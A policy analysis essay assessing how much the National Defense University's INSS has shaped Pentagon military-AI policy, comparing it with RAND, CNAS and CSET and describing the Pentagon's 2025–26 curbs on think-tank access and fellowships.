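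Replicator's results are also hard to judge because much of the program is secret. The first systems reached the forces in May 2024. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the program. A former officer from the unit said "hundreds" of systems had arrived by June 2025 and thousands more were on contract. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, do not know whether industry met the target of several thousand by August.

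After that deadline the program continued under the new administration but moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal reported that delays were one reason for the move. In December 2025 the head of Indo-Pacific Command said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. Congress had provided $500 million for the same kind of system in its July 2025 budget law, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding Replicator's capabilities. A second round, on defending bases against small drones, passed to a separate task force that announced its first purchase in January 2026.

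### The China Center and official views of China

In 1999 Congress ordered INSS to set up the China Center to research China's military. That October, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999) required the Secretary of Defense to report on Chinese military power, which created a regular need for such research. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* quotes the provision, which called for an assessment of China's strategy, military organizations, operational concepts and technological development over the next 20 years.

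The center therefore works on the same questions that the Pentagon has to answer for Congress. The two groups of analysts probably know each other's work, but agreement between them is weak evidence of influence. Analysts who study the same army, often from the same Chinese documents, should frequently reach the same conclusions, and the Pentagon has its own intelligence agencies to draw on.

The dates suggest that INSS followed official strategy at least as much as it led. The Pentagon made long-term competition with China and Russia its main priority in January 2018. *Strategic Assessment 2020*, with chapters by Hoffman on great-power competition and on strategies for China, appeared almost three years later. That order fits an institute that takes its research themes from national strategies. Hoffman's account of the origins of the strategy's thinking on China also points to Colby, who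 was at the Pentagon, rather than to the center.

China publicly announced its AI ambitions in 2017, so US officials did not need a specialist to discover them, but a specialist can help with the harder question of whether the Chinese military can use the technology well. Saunders and Wuthnow spoke at the Pentagon about the book *China's Quest for Military Supremacy* in March 2026, two months after the Pentagon issued its current AI strategy, though officials could have read the book in 2025.

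### The AI papers and the policies of 2026

Most of INSS's recent papers on AI came out too late to have shaped that strategy, which Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. Among the institute's main papers on human control, only *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from September 2025, is clearly earlier. The others date from January to September 2026.

In the strategy, the Department of War set out to become an "AI-first" force. It ordered seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. New models should reach users within 30 days of their public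 release, and suppliers will have to accept "any lawful use" of their products. A board meets monthly to remove obstacles and can waive any requirement not set by law.

Annett and Giordano had recommended nearly the opposite four months earlier, when they accepted that requiring human approval would cause delay. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. If the memorandum's drafters knew the September paper, they did not follow its advice, since the memorandum sets no rule on human approval and does not mention Directive 3000.09.

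Some of the later papers look like reactions to Pentagon policy. Giordano and Annett's April essay discussed the plan to put commercial models on military networks. Annett's February paper on the advantage of deciding faster fits Hegseth's slogan "speed wins", but it appeared a month after he used it. Such papers can still affect how officers carry out a policy or how officials revise it.

The strategy cites an executive order, the administration's AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's own 2021 memorandum on data, but no think tank. This reveals very little about INSS in particular, since official strategies seldom name outside research even when their drafters have used it. Searching for the institute's name is also unreliable because even people in the field get it wrong. The Army War College's host introduced Hoffman as coming from the "Institute for Strategic Studies," and the Atlantic Council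 placed Hammes at the "Institute of National Security Studies," which is almost the name of the Israeli institute.

A White House memorandum on AI in national security, issued later in 2026, came closer to something INSS authors had proposed. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement by Rocco for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes its main provisions. The memorandum directs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, speed up the purchase of advanced models from several suppliers and establish a test range for AI. It also calls for standard testing methods and a national security curriculum on AI, which NDU might eventually teach.

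The directive was last revised in 2023, so the order fit the schedule Annett and Giordano had asked for, a review every two to three years. But many people could have thought of updating a three-year-old rule on a technology that changes this fast. Vice President J.D. Vance had called for safeguards on autonomous weapons a week before the memorandum, and Rocco's group was pressing Congress for stronger AI provisions in the annual defense bill. An update could also go against what Annett and Giordano wanted, because Hegseth's strategy required officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with its emphasis on speed.

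The wording of the updated directive would be a better test of Annett and Giordano's influence than the decision to update it. They have made some fairly distinctive proposals, such as a "near the loop" role for human supervisors and decision logs for independent auditors. If the Pentagon adopted several of these using their terminology, it would be much harder to attribute the match to Ukraine, China or the general mood in Washington.

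## How it compares with RAND, CNAS and CSET

Officials can get analysis of military AI from many organizations besides INSS, and three of these, RAND, CNAS and CSET, have left a clearer public record. RAND is a nonprofit that began in 1946 as a research project for the Army Air Forces and became independent two years later. It now runs four federally funded research centers, which are outside organizations that do studies under long-term government sponsorship. Three are for the Pentagon and one is for the Department of Homeland Security.

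The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is an independent Washington think tank that opened in 2007. Several of its leaders came from senior Pentagon jobs or left for them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. Its researchers study the security effects of AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, often with datasets they build themselves.

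| | INSS | RAND | CNAS | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | The Pentagon | Federal agencies, plus gifts | Foundations, companies, individuals and governments | Philanthropy |
| Who picks the questions | Mostly Pentagon officials | Mostly clients and grantmakers | Its own staff, within what donors will fund | Its own staff, within what donors will fund |
| Typical AI work | Short conceptual essays | Long commissioned assessments | Policy reports | Studies of public records |
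| Publication | After Pentagon review; some work stays private | Mostly public, some classified | Public | Public |
| A move into or out of government | Frank Hoffman, adviser to the Secretary in 2017 | Jason Matheny, from the White House in 2022 | Robert Work, Deputy Secretary from 2014 | Jason Matheny, to the White House in 2021 |
| Best case for influence on military AI | T.X. Hammes's language in the Replicator speech | 2019 review of the Pentagon's AI work | *20YY* (2014) | *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) |

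### Money and the choice of questions

RAND is by far the largest of the four. Its net revenue in fiscal year 2025 was $469.7 million, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. The Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies paid $82.1 million of that, the Air Force $55.7 million and the Army $47.1 million. These payments total about $185 million, roughly 25 times the approximately $7.2 million that INSS reported in 2022.

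The gap in staff is just as wide. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, estimates in *How many employees does The RAND have?* (2026) that RAND has about 2,087 employees, against 47 at INSS in 2022. In October 2025 RAND laid off 192 people, about four times INSS's 2022 staff. A spokesman quoted in Casuso's *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (2025) called this a return to the staffing levels of a few years earlier.

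RAND and INSS share many customers. RAND lists the funders that commissioned at least $100,000 of its work under way in fiscal 2025. Nine of them are also on INSS's list of sponsors, including the Joint Staff, Indo-Pacific Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. RAND's list also includes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central office for AI, which is not on INSS's list. RAND does not disclose what work that office commissioned.

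Sponsors steer RAND's research much as they steer INSS's. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. It has somewhat more freedom to choose its topics than INSS, however, because it uses gifts and a modest endowment to study subjects too new or too urgent for a client to fund. RAND received $59.2 million in contributions in fiscal 2025, about eight times the total INSS reported in 2022, though most of RAND's contributions had nothing to do with defense.

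Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, launched CSET with a $55 million grant. The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving, and RAND lists a gift made on its recommendation among its largest for 2025. One funder's view of which AI questions matter can therefore reach the Pentagon through two institutions that look independent of each other. INSS doesn't have that problem, but the Pentagon funds it and can influence its choice of questions even more strongly.

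### RAND's review of the Pentagon

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress required the Pentagon official who coordinated its AI work to complete a study of AI, but let the department choose the researchers. According to the preface of RAND's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main AI office, asked RAND in December 2018 for an independent assessment in the spirit of that requirement.

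RAND published its assessment a year later. Its researchers found the department's position in AI "significantly challenged across all dimensions" they assessed, C4ISRNET (2019) reported. Data was one of the weak points. The Pentagon often had no data, and when it did have some, people struggled to trace its source, understand it, access it or move it between systems.

In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) recommended managerial remedies. They wanted the AI offices to have authority and resources that matched their task of spreading the technology. They also wanted the JAIC and the armed services' own AI organizations to write five-year plans with metrics and baselines, since without a baseline nobody could tell whether further spending had improved anything. The department, they recommended, should review its AI investments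 once or twice a year.

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called the report "a thorough and thoughtful critique" in a statement that MeriTalk quoted. He said the department would use it, along with reports from the National Security Commission on AI and the Defense Innovation Board, to plan its next steps. INSS's work on AI has received no comparable public endorsement.

That is good evidence of access and of a promise to act on the advice, but weaker evidence of influence, because three reports arrived at about the same time. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The merger was broadly in line with RAND's advice on authority, but other advisers had also called for stronger leadership on AI.

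The episode also shows how much criticism a sponsored institution can publish, since the Pentagon commissioned the study and RAND released an unflattering result. INSS fellows do criticize policy, as Annett and Giordano did when they argued that the directive on autonomous weapons was out of date. But they have not published a comparable audit of how the department runs its AI programs, and doing so would be awkward because the Pentagon employs them.

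RAND has continued to work for the Department of War. Its recent *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* draws on RAND research to help the department's "Drone Dominance" effort, and another recent study examines what AI means for defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. INSS has specialists in both subjects. RAND has also evaluated how well large language models understand technical policy reports, while INSS's essays on AI include no tests of this kind.

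### Robert Work and "20YY"

In January 2014 Robert Work, the chief executive of CNAS, and Shawn Brimley, its director of studies, argued in *20YY* (Work and Brimley 2014) that guided weapons and the networks that direct them were spreading to other states and to armed groups. They also argued that the cost of personnel and crewed systems was rising rapidly. They expected "unmanned and autonomous systems" to become central to war and urged the United States to prepare.

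Within months Work was Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-highest official in the Pentagon. There he promoted the "third offset strategy," which aimed to counter the growing strength of China and Russia with new technology, especially autonomy and teams of people and machines. CNAS later wrote that *20YY* "became the intellectual foundation" of that strategy. The claim comes from a foreword in memory of Brimley, who died in January 2018, and people tend to be generous in such tributes. But it is plausible, since Work both co-wrote the report and drove the strategy.

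Hammes published *The Future of Warfare* only six months after CNAS published *20YY*, and his argument for cheap autonomous weapons overlapped with that paper's. INSS had less influence than CNAS because Hammes stayed at his institute, while Work moved to an office from which he could direct budgets.

This makes a stronger case for Work's influence than for CNAS's. He would have taken his ideas to the Pentagon from any employer, as Hoffman would have, but CNAS gave him a co-author, a staff and a place to write between government jobs. Work and Brimley thanked Hoffman, then an INSS fellow, for his insights during the drafting, so INSS had a small part in the report too. They also thanked Michael Horowitz, who nine years later helped plan Replicator.

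CNAS depends on such connections. In *While We Can*, Brimley (2015) acknowledged a "great intellectual debt" to Work, who was by then in office, but added that he had not consulted him on the paper. Brimley had served in the Office of the Secretary and on the National Security Council staff from 2009 to 2012. The foreword was by Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS who had run Pentagon policy under President Obama, and William Lynn, a former Deputy Secretary. No regulation gives CNAS a hearing in the Pentagon, so its access varies with the influence of people like these.

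### CSET's count of Chinese contracts

CSET's best-known work on military AI, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), examined what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were buying. CSET noted that most analysts had concentrated on what the PLA hoped to do with AI, partly because the PLA keeps its actual capabilities secret.

CSET's "Harnessed Lightning" analyzed 343 AI-related contracts from PLA units and state-owned defense companies, found among tens of thousands of procurement records, according to The Record. It concluded that China was moving quickly to make AI an integral part of its military modernization. Public records leave out secret purchases, and a contract does not prove that the product works. But other researchers can repeat the search and dispute the result, which they cannot do with an essay on how commanders ought to think.

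CSET returned to the subject in 2025 with *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of who wins these contracts. The study found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still led, making up eleven of the fifteen biggest winners. But close to three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it covered were "nontraditional vendors," firms that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups.

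Both findings can be true because there are so many of these vendors. About 250 firms shared the 764 contracts, roughly three each. This is a practical problem for US officials, since export controls aimed at a few famous state companies would miss most of the suppliers.

It is harder to name a decision that either study changed. CSET's influence probably comes mainly from giving all sides of the argument the same figures, and from its alumni. Jason Matheny, its founding director, went to the White House in 2021 and became president of RAND in 2022.

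INSS's China Center also studies China's military, but it pays more attention to organization and strategy than to purchases. It has held conferences on the subject with RAND, so the two are partners as well as competitors in this area. Neither can claim all the credit for ideas that officials pick up at these conferences.

### Private advice, classrooms and reputation

Defenders of INSS can object that this comparison is unfair because any count of citations would understate what the institute does. RAND and CSET publish most of their work for anyone to cite. An INSS fellow may spend months on a paper for one combatant command, or an afternoon teaching a class of colonels, and neither will produce citations.

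That is true, but RAND also does classified work for many of the same offices and still has a public record of influence. RAND's size doesn't explain the difference either, because CNAS's *20YY* had two authors and CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* had three. INSS has enough people to produce a study of that kind, but it has not published a finding on AI that officials needed and could not easily get elsewhere.

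The objection is stronger on teaching, since CNAS and CSET have far less access to future generals than NDU does. But the university's students read widely. A report on robotics from the Eisenhower School, which the National Defense University (2017) posted online, quotes a passage on preparing for "war in the Robotic Age" that closely matches the language of *20YY*. One report is a small sample, but it suggests that teaching at NDU can spread a rival's ideas as easily as those of INSS.

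Think-tank rankings do not settle the comparison either. The best known, a University of Pennsylvania project that published the *2019 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* (McGann, 2020), relied on votes. Before an earlier edition, the Dutch think tank HCSS urged its readers to take part and passed on the rules: they could not rank their own institution, and they were to disclose conflicts of interest and avoid political bias.

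Such a survey measures whether voters have heard of an institution and think well of it. Voters will know the institutions that publish often and appear in the news, but few can know what a command did with a private briefing. INSS's rank therefore would not show whether it had influenced the Pentagon on AI.

### The Pentagon's break with outside think tanks

Since mid-2025 the Pentagon has limited the access some of INSS's competitors have to its officials. That July it stopped officials from taking part in think-tank events, days after it withdrew from the Aspen Security Forum, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would vet every invitation. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*, he said it did not want to lend its name to groups that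 "run counter to the values of this administration."

Hegseth's September 15 memorandum was milder. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that it gave priority to organizations that behave professionally "even if they disagree with the Department's positions," but left wide discretion to refuse invitations. The Washington Times (2026) found that top officials have since gone to some events, but the armed services have lost some of their power to decide who may go.

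Each year some senior officers take fellowships at a university or think tank instead of attending a war college. *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values*, a Department of War memorandum of February 27, 2026, cancelled 93 of these fellowships at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. CNAS lost two and Georgetown lost six, while RAND was not among the 22 institutions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost seven and Carnegie Mellon lost five; both are leading universities in AI research.

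Parnell (2026), in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, said the programs no longer met the department's standards for "rigor, realism, and mission relevance." Researchers who spoke to NOTUS warned that the cuts would separate the military from institutions that study AI, a subject it calls a priority. Their concern is reasonable, because an officer who spends a year at CNAS or Georgetown takes ideas and contacts from there to the next command.

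The memorandum also named 21 possible replacements and the criteria they met, including "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department." That criterion gives any institution that wants officers a reason to avoid criticizing the Department publicly. Three of the candidates are research and teaching centers that the Pentagon runs. INSS is not among them, but this may mean little, because NDU already teaches senior officers in its own colleges.

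*The Pentagon's Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes the changes as a shift in influence rather than an end to it. INSS should gain some influence, because an official who needs permission to speak at a CNAS panel can still ask an INSS fellow for a paper. RAND should keep its place because its access depends mainly on contracts, not public events.

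Contracts can end suddenly, however. In 2025, after Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the office terminated all its work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs federally funded centers like RAND's. The institute's president told employees that it could not sustain its staffing, according to a letter that CBS News obtained. INSS has more protection because it exists by statute and is part of the department.

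But the Pentagon can put more pressure on an institute it owns. The overhaul of the war colleges is one example. Herbert, a retired Navy captain, writes in *Academic Freedom Is a National Security Imperative* (2026) that military academies and war colleges have also canceled courses, disinvited speakers and issued lists of topics. National Defense University Press is printing far fewer copies of *Joint Force Quarterly*, partly because of tight budgets, so fewer officers will have the journal in print.

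INSS's advantage may not last. The Washington Times reported that analysts generally agree a Democratic administration or a more moderate Republican one could reverse many of the department's most restrictive policies. If that happens, INSS will again have to compete for officials' attention with institutions that have published more evidence about AI.
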